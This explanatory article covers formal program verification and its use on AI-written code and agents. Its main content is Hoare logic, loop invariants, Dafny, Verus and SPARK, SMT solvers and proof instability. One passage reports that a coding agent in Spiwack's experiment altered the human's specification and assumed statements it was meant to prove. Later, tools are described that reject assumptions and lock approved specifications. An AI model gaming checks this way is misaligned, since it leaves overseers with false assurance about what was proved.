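# Proof-based software assurance and its use on AI-written code and AI agents

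## Proving a program correct: the basic ideas

Formal verification uses machine-checked mathematical proof to establish that a program meets a precise description of what it should do. *How can we reason about software?* (Leroy, 2021) traces the idea to papers by Alan Turing in 1949, Robert Floyd in 1967 and C. A. R. Hoare in 1969. For decades, few programmers used formal verification, because writing a proof usually took far more work than writing the program. AI is beginning to change this, because AI systems now produce code faster than people can read it and can also write many of the proofs.

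### Testing and proof

Programmers usually gain confidence in a program by testing it, which means running it on chosen inputs and comparing each output with the one they expected. Each test covers only one input. A routine that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ × 2⁶⁴ = 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A machine that ran a billion tests a second would need roughly 10²² years to try them all, nearly a trillion times the age of the universe.

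The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made the same point with a much smaller case. *Notes on Structured Programming* (Dijkstra, 1970) describes a computer at his university with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. Performing all 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years. The machine would perform only a negligible fraction of them in its whole life, but Dijkstra argues that the rest still matter because nobody knows in advance which ones will come up. Besides, a programmer who writes "the product of a and b" has stopped thinking about particular values, which is safe only if the circuit is right for all of them. Larger programs are also less likely to be right. If each part of a program is right with probability p, a program of N parts is right with probability of about p to the power N, so a thousand parts at 99.9%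 each give only about 37%.

Dijkstra concluded that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none. This is slightly overstated, as the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out, because one can try every input if the set is small and finite. A routine with a single 8-bit input has only 256 cases, so running them all shows whether it has bugs, but most programs have far too many possible inputs for this.

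A proof avoids checking inputs one by one by reasoning about the program itself. Suppose a routine takes a whole number n and returns n² − n, and the claim is that the result is always even. A tester could try a million values and find no exception, but other values would remain unchecked. The proof is that n² − n equals n × (n − 1), the product of two neighbouring whole numbers. One of them must be even, so the product is even. This argument covers every n because it relies on the structure of the formula rather than on any particular value.

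### Specifications, and two kinds of correctness

A program is correct only relative to a specification, a precise statement in logic of what the program must or must not do. The specification of a single routine normally has a precondition, which must hold before the routine runs, and a postcondition, which the routine then guarantees when it ends. Hoare (1969), in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, introduced the notation P{Q}R, which means that if P is true before program Q starts, R will be true when Q completes.

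Hoare's example divides x by y through repeated subtraction, giving a quotient q and a remainder r. All four are non-negative integers.

```
r := x;  q := 0;
while y <= r do
    r := r - y;  q := q + 1
```

With x = 17 and y = 5, the remainder r goes from 17 to 12, 7 and 2 while the quotient q goes from 0 to 3, and then the loop stops. The postcondition is that x = r + y × q and r is smaller than y, which holds here because 17 = 2 + 5 × 3 and 2 is smaller than 5. Both conditions are needed. Without the second, a program that set r to x and q to 0 would meet the specification on every input without doing any division.

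Hoare proved this postcondition with no precondition, even though the loop subtracts 0 from r forever if y is 0. The proof is still valid because a statement in Hoare's notation covers only runs that end. Computer scientists call this partial correctness, meaning that if the program ends, its result is right. Total correctness means that the program also ends. Manna and Pnueli, in *Axiomatic Approach to Total Correctness of Programs*, extended Hoare's method so that one proof could establish both that a program ends and that its result is right. With the precondition that y is greater than 0, the division loop must stop, because r shrinks by at least 1 on every pass and cannot drop below 0.

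### Safety and liveness

Many programs, such as servers and operating systems, run indefinitely and have no final result to describe. People instead specify two basic kinds of properties of the whole run.

A safety property states that something bad never happens, for example that a program never writes outside its own memory or that an account balance never falls below zero. A run that violates a safety property does so at a particular step, so a record of the run up to that step is enough to show the violation. A liveness property states that something good eventually happens, for example that every request eventually gets a reply. No finite record can refute this, because the reply may still come. Partial correctness is a safety property and termination is a liveness property. "Every request gets a reply within ten seconds" is also a safety property, although it resembles liveness, because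 a violation occurs at a definite moment, when the ten seconds run out.

A supervisor that can halt a running program can enforce a safety property by stopping the program just before a step that would violate it, but it has no comparable way to make something good happen. A program that does nothing satisfies most of the safety properties people would write down, so a proof of safety alone is no evidence that the program is useful.

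### What a tool's approval is worth

A verification tool is sound if it never accepts a false claim, and complete if it accepts every true one. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, since a tool that rejects everything is sound and a tool that accepts everything is complete. Soundness matters more for assurance, because an unsound tool can approve an incorrect program, so its approval is unreliable. An incomplete tool creates extra work, because it will sometimes raise a false alarm about a correct program or give up on it.

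Even a sound tool's approval of a program rests on assumptions. Everything that must be right for a proof to establish what it is supposed to is usually called the trusted base. It consists of the specification, the checker, the model of the machine and any assumptions left unproved. The model of the machine is easy to overlook. In ordinary arithmetic, n² − n is never negative when n is a whole number. On a computer with signed 64-bit numbers that wrap around on overflow, n = 4,000,000,000 gives a negative result. Hoare listed three ways a machine might handle overflow: it can produce no result, return the largest number it can represent, or wrap around. A proof that relies on one of these applies only to machines that behave that way.

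The number of things a user must trust depends on how much else has been proved. Hoare thought that once the program, its compiler (which translates the programmer's code into machine instructions) and the hardware design all had proofs, only the reliability of the electronics would limit one's confidence. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), an essay by a researcher who works on verified compilers, a user with a verified compiler need trust only the specification and the proof checker. That is about right for the software, but it leaves out the hardware.

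### Why no tool can decide everything

No tool can correctly decide, for every program and every property, whether the program has the property. In the 1920s the mathematician David Hilbert hoped for a mechanical procedure that would settle whether any given mathematical statement follows from the axioms, and in the 1930s Alonzo Church and Turing independently showed that there is none. The corresponding problem for programs is the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program ends on a given input. If a routine H could always do this correctly, one could write a program D that takes a program's text and uses H to find out whether that program ends when given its own text. D would then loop forever if H answers that the program ends, and stop if H answers that it does not. When D is run on its own text, H's answer is therefore wrong, so no such H can exist. Rice's theorem extends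 the result to every property of what a program computes, except properties that all programs have or that none have. One such property is "returns zero on every input". For any program and input, one can build a new program that ignores its own input, runs the old program on the given input, and then returns zero. The new program has the property exactly when the old one ends on that input, so a tool that could decide the property could also decide halting.

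The theorems rule out only an automatic procedure that works for all programs. Any particular program may still have a short proof that can be found, and checking a finished proof is mechanical. Real computers have finite memory, so in principle halting can be decided by going through every state, but this helps little in practice because even one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states.

Tool builders deal with this limit in three ways, which they often combine. They can restrict the question until it becomes decidable, for instance by allowing only models with a finite number of states. They can accept false alarms. For example, if x lies between 0 and 10, an analyser that tracks only the range of each variable will compute that x − x + 1 lies between −9 and 11. If the program divides by this expression, the analyser will warn of a possible division by zero, although the value is always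 1. Or they can have a person or an AI system supply the proof steps that the tool cannot find, which the tool then checks.

### The families of tools

Arnaud Spiwack, a former head of research at the software consultancy Tweag, describes the field as a spectrum. At one end, Spiwack (2026), in *Are we formal proofs yet?*, puts methods that run on their own but can prove only certain properties of certain programs. At the other end are methods that can prove anything in mathematics, provided that somebody does the proving. Roughly in that order, the main families are these:

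- Static analysers read the program text without running it and look for a fixed class of faults, such as access beyond the end of an array. The user supplies only the program, and then has to sort through the false alarms.
- Model checkers search the states that a system can reach, looking for a violation of a property. They need a system, or a simplified model of one, that is small enough to search.
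- SMT solvers decide automatically whether a formula about numbers, arrays and similar data has a solution. Programmers seldom use them directly; other tools translate questions about code into such formulas.
- Program verifiers, of which Dafny is an example, take code together with preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants that the programmer has written beside it. They turn all this into formulas and pass them to an SMT solver.
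- Proof assistants, such as Lean, Rocq and Isabelle, let a person state almost any mathematical claim and build the proof step by step, while a small program called the kernel checks the result.

The most expressive proof tools are expensive to use. The software company Galois, in *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, calls interactive provers such as Lean the most powerful and trustworthy of the formal tools, but says that even experts find the proofs slow and error-prone to write. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, gives the example of the operating-system kernel seL4. Verifying its 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or half a working day per line of C. Kleppmann argues that for most software, the expected cost of the bugs is lower than the cost of such a proof.

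### Language models, agents and tool calls

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue a text piece by piece. On its own it produces only text. It becomes an agent when another program gives it a task and a list of tools and runs it in a loop. To use a tool, the model writes a request in a fixed format, known as a tool call, that names the tool and gives the details, such as the file to read, the command to run, the message to send or the payment to make. The surrounding program carries out the request, adds the result to the text that the model sees, and runs the model again, until the model writes a final answer. The record of all the calls and results in one run is called a trace. People approve few of the individual steps, and sometimes none.

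A coding agent is an agent with tools to read and change files and run compilers and tests. If those tools include a proof assistant, it can also write proofs. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* reports that one such agent produced about 7,800 lines of proof about a compiler in four days. The agent wrote a piece of proof, compiled it, diagnosed the error and tried again, often unattended for hours. A researcher chose the next part to prove and gave hints in plain language when the agent got stuck.

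Because the model only requests actions and a separate program performs them, a check can be placed between the request and the action. Proof can therefore be applied to the rules for what an agent may do, as well as to the code it writes.

### Code that outruns its reviewers

In most organisations, a programmer submits a change as a pull request, and a colleague reads it before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measures how this practice changed at one mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer had told the engineers to double their output with AI. It covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of changes reviewed by a human fell from 89%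 to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to about 21%. Automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes, one measure of quality, stayed flat or fell slightly. But He and colleagues caution that such measures miss many defects, and that a company with unlimited AI budgets is closer to an upper bound than to an average. Open-source projects show a milder version of the pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter in AI research repositories, and finds that human review declines as signs of automation increase. Pull requests with traces of AI typically had a review rate about 8 percentage points lower than the others, but the gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor, so a few prolific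 accounts may explain it.

People disagree on what to do about this. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes one camp that sees human review as the bottleneck and another that wants people accountable at every step. The software company StrongDM has instructed its agents that humans must not review code at all.

Proof looks like a way out of this dispute. Kleppmann would rather have the AI prove its code correct than have people review it. It does not matter if a model writes nonsense in a proof, because the checker will reject it and the agent can try again. If models also make proofs cheap, the old economic objection will no longer hold, but the master's thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) still describes verified code as too expensive for most production use, even as language models speed up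 the work.

Spiwack tested the strong form of the proposal. He wrote the specifications for a small SAT solver (a program that decides whether a logical formula can be made true) and left nearly all the code and all the proofs to a coding agent. This was much faster than writing the program and proofs by hand but, in his judgement, slower than writing the program alone. He guesses that the proofs took a hundred times as much of the model's output as the code did. He stresses that this was a single small experiment, but it bears on the weakest point in the argument, which is how much reading a proof saves. Kleppmann accepts that the difficulty moves to the specification, and expects this to be worthwhile because a specification is much easier to write than a proof. Spiwack's central invariant was about 50 lines long, and he got it wrong at first. He also caught the agent altering his specification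 and assuming statements that it was supposed to prove. The specification did not cover which algorithm the code used or how fast it ran, so he still had to read the code carefully. He had no real specification against which to prove the parser and the command-line interface correct.

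## From code and specification to logical formulas

A program verifier translates code and its specification into logical formulas called verification conditions, which contain no program statements. If every condition is valid, meaning true for all values of its variables, the code meets the specification. Most of this translation is mechanical, except for loops, where a person or an AI system has to supply an idea.

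### Working backwards from the result

Most later authors write Hoare's P{Q}R as {P} S {R}, with S for the code, and call it a Hoare triple. For example, {x > 7} x := x + 3 {x > 10} is true, while {x > 0} x := x + 3 {x > 10} is false, because x could start at 1.

The first triple would also be true with the precondition x > 100 or x = 50, but x > 7 is more useful because it admits every starting value that works. Dijkstra (1975), in *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs*, called this the weakest precondition, written wp(S, R). It holds in exactly those starting states from which S is certain to end with R true. Hoare's preconditions only had to be sufficient, and only for partial correctness. A tool that can compute wp(S, R) can check a triple by checking the single formula P ⇒ wp(S, R), where ⇒ means "implies".

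For an assignment, the weakest precondition is the postcondition with the new value written in place of the variable:

```
wp(x := E, R)  =  R with E in place of x
```

For a condition to be true of x after the assignment x := E, it must be true of E beforehand. For example, for x > 10 to be true after x := x + 3, x + 3 > 10 must be true before it, which is the same as x > 7. The substitution must go from the postcondition back to the precondition. Substituting forwards from the precondition x = 5 through the assignment x := 3 would give 3 = 5, which is false.

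For two statements in a row, the tool handles the last one first and uses the answer as the goal for the one before it:

```
wp(S1; S2, R)  =  wp(S1, wp(S2, R))
```

The usual way to swap two variables is t := x; x := y; y := t, with the goal x = B and y = A. Working backward through the last statement turns the goal into x = B and t = A. The middle statement turns that into y = B and t = A, and the first turns that into x = A and y = B. So the code swaps any two starting values A and B.

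A branch has to reach the goal whichever way it goes:

```
wp(if B then S1 else S2, R)  =  (B ⇒ wp(S1, R)) and (not B ⇒ wp(S2, R))
```

Dijkstra used this kind of reasoning to write code as well as to check it. Suppose m should become the larger of x and y, so that R is "(m = x or m = y) and m ≥ x and m ≥ y". The weakest precondition of m := x for R simplifies to x ≥ y, so that is the test to put before the assignment. For m := y it is y ≥ x, which covers the remaining cases.

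Loops are harder. By Dijkstra's definition, the weakest precondition of a loop holds if there is some number k such that the loop ends after at most k passes with R true. This is exact but awkward to use, because it amounts to a separate condition for each k, and each one contains the one before. Tools rely on Hoare's rule instead, which needs an invariant I:

```
if {I and B} S {I}, then {I} while B do S {I and not B}
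```

If one pass preserves I whenever the loop condition B holds, then any number of passes preserves I. When the loop stops, B is false. Proving that the loop stops also requires a whole-number measure that shrinks with each pass, like the remainder in the division program.

When one routine calls another, the verifier uses only the called routine's specification. The caller must establish the precondition and may then assume only the postcondition. Hoare pointed out that a programmer can therefore replace a routine with any other that meets the same specification, and the rest of the proof remains valid.

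The formulas can become very large. Applied literally, the branch rule copies R into both halves, so 20 branches in a row produce about a million (2²⁰) copies. Practical tools avoid this by storing each shared part once and referring to it. In slides from 2026, the Lean project said this translation step has not scaled well inside proof assistants. Velvet, a Dafny-style verifier built in Lean, used to be about three times slower than Dafny. After it moved to a new framework that preserves such sharing, it was faster on 24 of 27 benchmarks, although these results are preliminary.

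### The largest element of an array

Let a be an array of n whole numbers in positions 0 to n − 1, and let m be the result of a routine that finds the largest. The precondition is n ≥ 1, because an empty array has no largest element. There are two postconditions:

- No element exceeds the result: for every k with 0 ≤ k < n, a[k] ≤ m.
- The result occurs in the array: for some k with 0 ≤ k < n, a[k] = m.

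The code goes through the array from left to right and keeps the largest value so far:

```
m := a[0];  i := 1
while i < n do
    if a[i] > m then m := a[i]
    i := i + 1
```

The invariant is that m is the largest of the first i elements. Written out, it has three parts:

```
1 ≤ i ≤ n
for every k with 0 ≤ k < i:  a[k] ≤ m
for some k with 0 ≤ k < i:   a[k] = m
```

First, the invariant must be true on entry to the loop. The code has set m to a[0] and i to 1, so the assignment rule substitutes these values for m and i in the invariant. The first part becomes 1 ≤ 1 ≤ n, which follows from the precondition. The other two parts now concern only position 0, where they become a[0] ≤ a[0] and a[0] = a[0].

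Next, each pass must preserve the invariant. Suppose that it holds and that i < n, so the loop makes another pass. Afterwards it must hold with i + 1 in place of i. The bounds are fine, because i < n means that i + 1 is at most n. The branch leaves two cases for the other parts:

- If a[i] > m, the new result is a[i]. The earlier elements were at most the old m, so they are smaller than a[i], and the new result occurs at position i.
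- If a[i] ≤ m, the result stays the same. The earlier elements were already at most m, and now a[i] is too. The result still occurs where it did before.

Finally, the invariant must imply the postconditions when the loop stops. At that point i < n is false, and the invariant gives i ≤ n, so i = n. Replacing i with n turns the last two parts of the invariant into the two postconditions. Without the bound i ≤ n, m could be a value from beyond the end of the array.

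The termination measure is n − i. The invariant keeps it from going below zero, and each pass through the loop lowers it by 1. A verifier also checks that the code never reads outside the array. Reading a[0] is safe because n ≥ 1, and reading a[i] is safe because 1 ≤ i < n inside the loop.

On [5, 3, 7] the loop makes two passes:

| When the program tests i < n | i | m | First i elements | n − i |
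|---|---|---|---|---|
| On entry | 1 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| After the first pass | 2 | 5 | 5, 3 | 1 |
| After the second pass | 3 | 7 | 5, 3, 7 | 0 |

Suppose the specification had only the first postcondition. A routine that ignores the array and returns 100 would satisfy it on [5, 3, 7], since no element exceeds 100. With a precondition that the elements are exam marks out of 100, a verifier would prove this routine correct for every array. Without that precondition, an element could exceed 100, but on a machine with 64-bit numbers the routine could return the largest 64-bit number instead. The second postcondition rules out both routines, since neither number occurs in [5, 3, 7]. It is not enough on its own either, since a routine that always returns a[0] would satisfy it.

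If the routine may write to the array, it can satisfy both postconditions by setting every element to 0 and returning 0. The specification therefore also has to require that the array stays unchanged. Gaps like these are easy to miss, including when an AI system writes the specification.

Yu and Martins (2026), in *Diversifying to Verify*, had a language model write specifications for 73 programming tasks. For tasks that involve finding a best value, the specifications usually had the same two parts as the array example, requiring that some valid candidate achieve the result and that no valid candidate beat it.

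### Finding the invariant

The array proof was routine once it had an invariant, but the rules do not produce one. Dijkstra asked which parts of programming are a formal routine and which need invention. He concluded that designing a branch is reasonably straightforward, while designing a loop requires inventing an invariant and a measure.

The postcondition is often a good place to start when looking for a loop invariant. In *Loop invariants*, Furia, Meyer and Velder (2012) examined 21 algorithms and described their invariants as generalised forms of the postcondition. In the array example, the generalisation is to replace n with i. Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor of two positive numbers a and b needs a less obvious step. It starts with x = a and y = b and repeatedly subtracts the smaller from the larger until they are equal. The postcondition is x = gcd(a, b), and the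 invariant is gcd(x, y) = gcd(a, b), with x and y both positive. The proof that each pass preserves the invariant relies on the fact that replacing the larger number with the difference leaves the greatest common divisor unchanged, which can't be derived by rearranging the postcondition.

A loop may have several suitable invariants. *A Complete Approach to Loop Verification with Invariants and Summaries* (2020) gives two different invariants for another loop that finds the maximum of an array. Two indices start at opposite ends of the array, and each pass moves one of them inwards, eliminating an element that is no larger than the one at the other index. Both invariants are strong enough to prove the loop correct.

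It is also possible for an invariant to be true in every run and still be useless, because it is too weak to be preserved. Consider this loop:

```
s := 0;  d := 1
while s < limit do
    s := s + d;  d := d + 2
```

The values of s are 0, 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, so "s is a perfect square" is true every time the program reaches the loop test. But a verifier will reject it as an invariant. The verifier assumes only the invariant about s and d at the start of a pass, so the pass must preserve it from every state in which it holds, including states that the program never reaches. For example, the program never reaches s = 4 and d = 3, because d is 5 when s is 4, but a pass from that state would change s to 7, which is not a perfect square.

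The solution is to strengthen the invariant to one that can be proved, namely that s = k² and d = 2k + 1 for some whole number k. If this holds before a pass, then afterwards s is k² + 2k + 1, which is (k + 1)², and d is 2(k + 1) + 1, so the same statement holds for k + 1.

*LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering, 2026) describes a workflow that includes a test for this weakness. Anthropic's Claude models write the invariants and proofs. Before anyone attempts a proof, a tool runs a Python version of the program on random inputs. It takes a state from a real run, changes it, and keeps the changed state if the proposed invariant still holds. If running the loop body from that state breaks the invariant, the invariant is too weak. The test can find counterexamples but cannot rule them out. In the largest of the paper's 37 verified algorithms, which tests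 whether a graph stays connected when any two of its points are removed, one invariant went through many revisions before it was both true and preserved.

Yu and Martins found signs that invariants also make proof harder for AI systems. For each task, a model wrote two programs with loops and two recursive ones (in which a routine calls itself on a smaller part of the problem), for a total of 292. Every program passed its tests. A model then added the annotations needed for proof. On the first attempt, 58 of the 146 recursive programs passed verification, compared with 38 of the 146 loop programs. After two rounds of repair, 84 recursive programs and 70 loop programs passed. Yu and Martins attribute the difference mainly to the need for loop invariants, since a recursive program often has the same structure as its specification. They chose tasks that suit automatic proof, so the comparison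 between the two groups is more informative than the success rates.

Of the 138 programs that remained unverified, 62 had only one goal left to prove. For one of these, Yu and Martins added the missing facts by hand and completed the proof without changing the executable code.

### Two names for one location

The assignment rule assumes that x := 2 changes only x. This assumption fails if y is another name for the same memory location, a situation programmers call aliasing. Under the rule, if y = 1 held before the assignment, it still holds afterward, because x does not occur in "y = 1". But if x and y share a location, y is now 2 and the conclusion is false. Aliasing is common in languages with pointers, which are values that hold memory addresses, and Hoare listed pointers among the features that present real difficulty.

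Array elements have the same problem, since a[i] := 2 also changes a[j] when i = j. Verifiers therefore treat the assignment as producing a new array that differs from the old one at position i. They can treat all of memory as one array in the same way. This is sound, but after each write through one pointer the verifier has to consider whether every other pointer holds the same address. With ten pointers, there are 45 pairs that might share an address. Each routine's specification must also make clear what the routine leaves unchanged, or nothing proved about memory before a call can be relied on after it.

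John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn, Samin Ishtiaq and Hongseok Yang developed separation logic to make this manageable. It extends Hoare's logic with statements about separate pieces of memory. The formula p ↦ 1 describes a piece of memory consisting of one location, at address p, that contains 1. The formula A ∗ B means that memory splits into two parts that do not overlap, with A true of one part and B true of the other. So p ↦ 1 ∗ q ↦ 1 already implies that p and q are different addresses. The main benefit comes from the frame rule:

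```
if {P} S {R}, then {P ∗ F} S {R ∗ F}
```

If S works correctly on the memory described by P, it also works when more memory is present, and it leaves the additional part F unchanged, provided that S does not assign to any variable that appears in F. A proof about a routine therefore needs to cover only the memory that the routine uses, however large the surrounding program is. However, the specifications must describe which memory each routine needs and gives back.

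The compiler for the programming language Rust handles much of this work by limiting when two names can refer to the same value. Each value has one owner, and other parts of the program can borrow it through references. While one reference is in use to change a value, no other reference to that value may be in use. Any number of references may exist at once if all are read-only. The compiler rejects ordinary code that breaks these rules, so the misleading x and y of the earlier example cannot occur in it. Verus, a verifier for Rust, relies on this check to treat a change made through a reference much like a simple assignment to a variable, without having to work out which other names might be affected. Aeneas, a tool described in the Lean slides, uses the same rules to translate Rust code into mathematical functions in Lean.

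This works less well for Rust code marked as unsafe, which may use pointers that the compiler does not check. To verify such code in Verus, the programmer has to pass around explicit permissions for memory locations, which play much the same role as p ↦ 1. The ownership rules therefore save the least work in the code that, according to the Lean slides, accounts for about two thirds of the vulnerabilities in Rust software.

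### Annotations beside the code

Verus and SPARK, like Dafny, keep the specification and invariants next to the code. Dafny is a language of its own, with a compiler that can produce code in C#, Java and several other languages. The array example looks like this in Dafny:

```
method Max(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> a[k] <= m
  ensures exists k :: 0 <= k < a.Length && a[k] == m
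{
  m := a[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < a.Length
    invariant 1 <= i <= a.Length
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] <= m
    invariant exists k :: 0 <= k < i && a[k] == m
    decreases a.Length - i
  {
    if a[i] > m { m := a[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The keyword "requires" marks the precondition, "ensures" marks the postconditions, and "decreases" gives the termination measure. No line needs to forbid the routine from changing the array, because a Dafny method may change existing objects only if it lists them in a "modifies" clause.

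Verus adds similar annotations to ordinary Rust code, and the compiler leaves them out of the finished program. The specification of the same routine is:

```
fn max(a: &Vec<i64>) -> (m: i64)
    requires a.len() > 0,
    ensures
        forall|k: int| 0 <= k < a.len() ==> a[k] <= m,
        exists|k: int| 0 <= k < a.len() && a[k] == m,
```

The symbol & marks a read-only reference, so here Rust's own rules prevent the routine from changing the array.

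SPARK is a subset of Ada, a language that engineers use in aircraft, railways and other systems where failures are dangerous. It puts the specification into the routine's declaration:

```
function Max (A : Int_Array) return Integer with
  Pre  => A'Length > 0,
  Post => (for all K in A'Range => A (K) <= Max'Result)
          and then (for some K in A'Range => A (K) = Max'Result);
```

In SPARK, loop invariants go inside the loop as "pragma Loop_Invariant". The compiler can turn annotations like this into run-time checks, which lets programmers test a specification before they try to prove anything. SPARK also limits aliasing, such as by forbidding a program to pass the same variable to a routine under two names if the routine writes to one of them.

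Dafny's int has no upper limit, but the Verus and SPARK versions above use fixed-size machine integers, so the verifier adds a condition that no calculation goes out of range. In the array loop, i + 1 stays in range because i is less than the length of the array.

Larger proofs usually need lemmas and ghost code as well as invariants. Lemmas are facts proved separately, and ghost code is used only in the proof and left out of the program that runs. In the array example, a ghost variable p could record where the current maximum occurs, which would simplify the third invariant to a[p] = m. These additions can be much longer than the code itself. The 37 Dafny algorithms of Wesselink and colleagues take up more than 74,000 lines and include over 2,300 lemmas.

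A reader who wants to know what a proof establishes can concentrate on the preconditions, the postconditions and the definitions they use, because a wrong invariant or lemma makes the verification fail. This no longer holds if the file contains an "assume" statement, which the verifier accepts without proof. Wesselink and colleagues therefore run a tool that rejects proofs with assumptions or added axioms. Once a person has approved a specification, another tool locks it and every definition it depends on, because a change to one of those definitions could weaken the specification without changing its text.

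## Automatic checking: solvers, model checkers and static analysers

A program verifier generates verification conditions and passes them to an SMT solver, which tries to prove or disprove each one without human help. Model checkers and static analysers also run automatically, without handwritten invariants, but they may cover only short runs or a small model of the system, or raise false alarms.

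### SMT solvers

A verifier checks a verification condition by sending its negation to an SMT solver, which searches for values that make the negation true. If the solver finds any, they are a counterexample to the condition. If it proves that there are none, it returns "unsat" (unsatisfiable), and the condition is valid.

Take binary search, which looks for a value in a sorted array by repeatedly checking the middle of the range between two positions, lo and hi. The usual code for the middle is (lo + hi) / 2, rounded down, and it has to lie inside the range:

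```
0 ≤ lo and lo ≤ hi  ⇒  lo ≤ (lo + hi) / 2 ≤ hi
```

Over the mathematical integers there is no counterexample, because lo + hi lies between 2 × lo and 2 × hi. If the program uses 32-bit integers, the largest possible value is 2,147,483,647, and the verifier adds a condition that the sum does not exceed it:

```
0 ≤ lo and lo ≤ hi and hi ≤ 2147483647  ⇒  lo + hi ≤ 2147483647
```

This one has a counterexample at lo = hi = 1,500,000,000, where the sum is 3,000,000,000. On a machine that wraps around, the sum becomes −1,294,967,296 and the midpoint −647,483,648, which is not a position in any array. Writing lo + (hi − lo) / 2 instead avoids the problem, since neither the difference nor the result can exceed hi. Ordinary tests would probably miss the fault, because it appears only in arrays of more than a billion elements.

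Inside the solver, a general search over true and false works together with modules for arithmetic, equality and other subjects. Shah, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Sundance*, show how with a loop that goes through a list and keeps a number ub that is at least as large as every element so far. Verus has to show that a pass preserves this invariant, so it asks the solver whether the invariant could hold before the pass and fail after it. In that case some position p, no greater than i, would hold an element larger than the new ub. The search splits this into two cases:

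- If p < i, the old invariant applies to p, so a[p] is at most the old ub, and the new ub is never smaller than the old one.
- Otherwise the arithmetic module deduces that p = i, and the equality module concludes that a[p] = a[i]. The loop body has just made ub at least as large as a[i].

Both cases contradict the assumption, so the answer is "unsat". When a module finds a contradiction, it reports the choices that caused it, and the search does not try that combination again. The real query for this small loop is about 6,000 lines long, because Verus includes many general facts about vectors and other standard types.

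The hardest step to automate is applying the old invariant to p. A statement about every position has infinitely many instances, and the solver has to pick a few useful ones, a process called quantifier instantiation. Verifiers guide this choice by attaching a pattern to each quantified statement. With the pattern a[j], the solver creates an instance of the invariant for each term of that form it finds, including a[p].

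This can go on forever. Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues (2026), in *A Deeper Look at Depth*, give this example:

```
for every x:  f(x + 1) > f(x)
f(0) > 0
f(3) < 0
```

With the pattern f(x), the term f(0) leads to the instance f(1) > f(0). That contains a new term, f(1), which leads to f(2) > f(1), and so on. Three instances are enough to contradict the last line. But if the last line were missing, there would be no contradiction, and the chain would never end. Verifiers therefore usually limit the depth of these chains and set a time limit. A solver that reaches the depth limit returns "unknown", and one that runs out of time returns no answer. In both cases the program may still be correct.

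An answer of "unsat" covers all values of the variables, provided that the solver is correct. This means trusting a large program. Shah and colleagues count 519,367 lines of code in Z3, the solver behind Dafny and Verus, and 358,294 in cvc5, a competing solver. Researchers have found bugs in existing solvers. Some solvers can output a proof of their answers, but program verifiers do not check these proofs.

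Sundance, a solver of 13,612 lines, is an attempt to shrink this part of the trusted base by producing a proof with every "unsat". A separate checker confirmed all the proofs from the evaluation except one, on which it ran out of time. For now, solvers that produce checkable proofs solve noticeably fewer queries automatically. Sundance solved 90.2% of a set of Verus queries within a minute, while Z3 without proofs solved 99.8%. That comparison favours Z3, since all the queries came from projects that their developers had already verified with it. On Dafny queries, Sundance solved 73.7%, while Z3 solved 98.0% without proofs and 66.5% with them.

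### Proof instability

A harmless edit, such as renaming a variable, can make the solver fail on a proof it used to finish in a second. The solver uses rules of thumb to decide what to try first, and the names and order of the facts in the query can affect those decisions. Verification engineers call this proof instability. It makes verified code harder to maintain, but it does not make the tool unsound, because an "unsat" for any version of the query is still a valid answer.

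In *Mariposa*, Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues (2023) measured the problem on 17,043 queries from six finished verification projects written in Dafny, F⋆ (a similar language) and a framework called Serval. They changed each query without changing its meaning, by shuffling the order of the facts, renaming the symbols, or giving the solver a different random seed. They made 60 variants of each query for each kind of change and gave Z3 a minute for each variant. Roughly speaking, a query was stable if Z3 proved at least 95% of the variants, unsolvable if it proved fewer than 5%, and unstable in between.

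With the newest version of Z3 at the time, 2.6% of the queries were unstable. The worst project was the Dafny version of Komodo, a piece of security software, where 5.0% of the 2,054 queries were unstable. An unrelated edit could therefore break the proof in about a hundred places. Zhou and colleagues think their figures understate the problem, because developers usually repair the most troublesome proofs before they publish a project.

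Raising the time limit from 60 to 150 seconds barely changed the share of unstable queries in two Dafny projects. New versions of the Z3 solver often made queries less stable, and 285 queries were stable under one release but unstable under a later one. Zhou and colleagues traced 192 of these to two small changes in how Z3 orders the parts of an "or" formula. One F⋆ project, vWasm, had almost no unstable queries under any version, but its developers had worked hard to achieve this. Among other things, they had switched off Z3's support for non-linear arithmetic and picked patterns by hand.

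Verus queries seem to be more stable. *Tunable Automation in Automated Program Verification* (2025) applies the same tool to Verus projects and finds no unstable queries among IronKV's 363 and five (0.34%) among Splinter's 1,472. But Shah and colleagues report that when Verus moved to a newer version of Z3 in 2026, the upgrade broke proofs in its standard library, its tests and six other projects that depend on it.

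Much of the instability comes from facts that a proof does not need. In *Context Pruning for More Robust SMT-based Program Verification*, Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues found that irrelevant context accounts for 78% of the instability in the query sets they examined. This fits the experience of Wesselink and colleagues with AI-written Dafny proofs. Their workflow first gets each proof obligation to pass in isolation, then needs a separate stage to make the whole file pass, because obligations that pass alone can still fail together.

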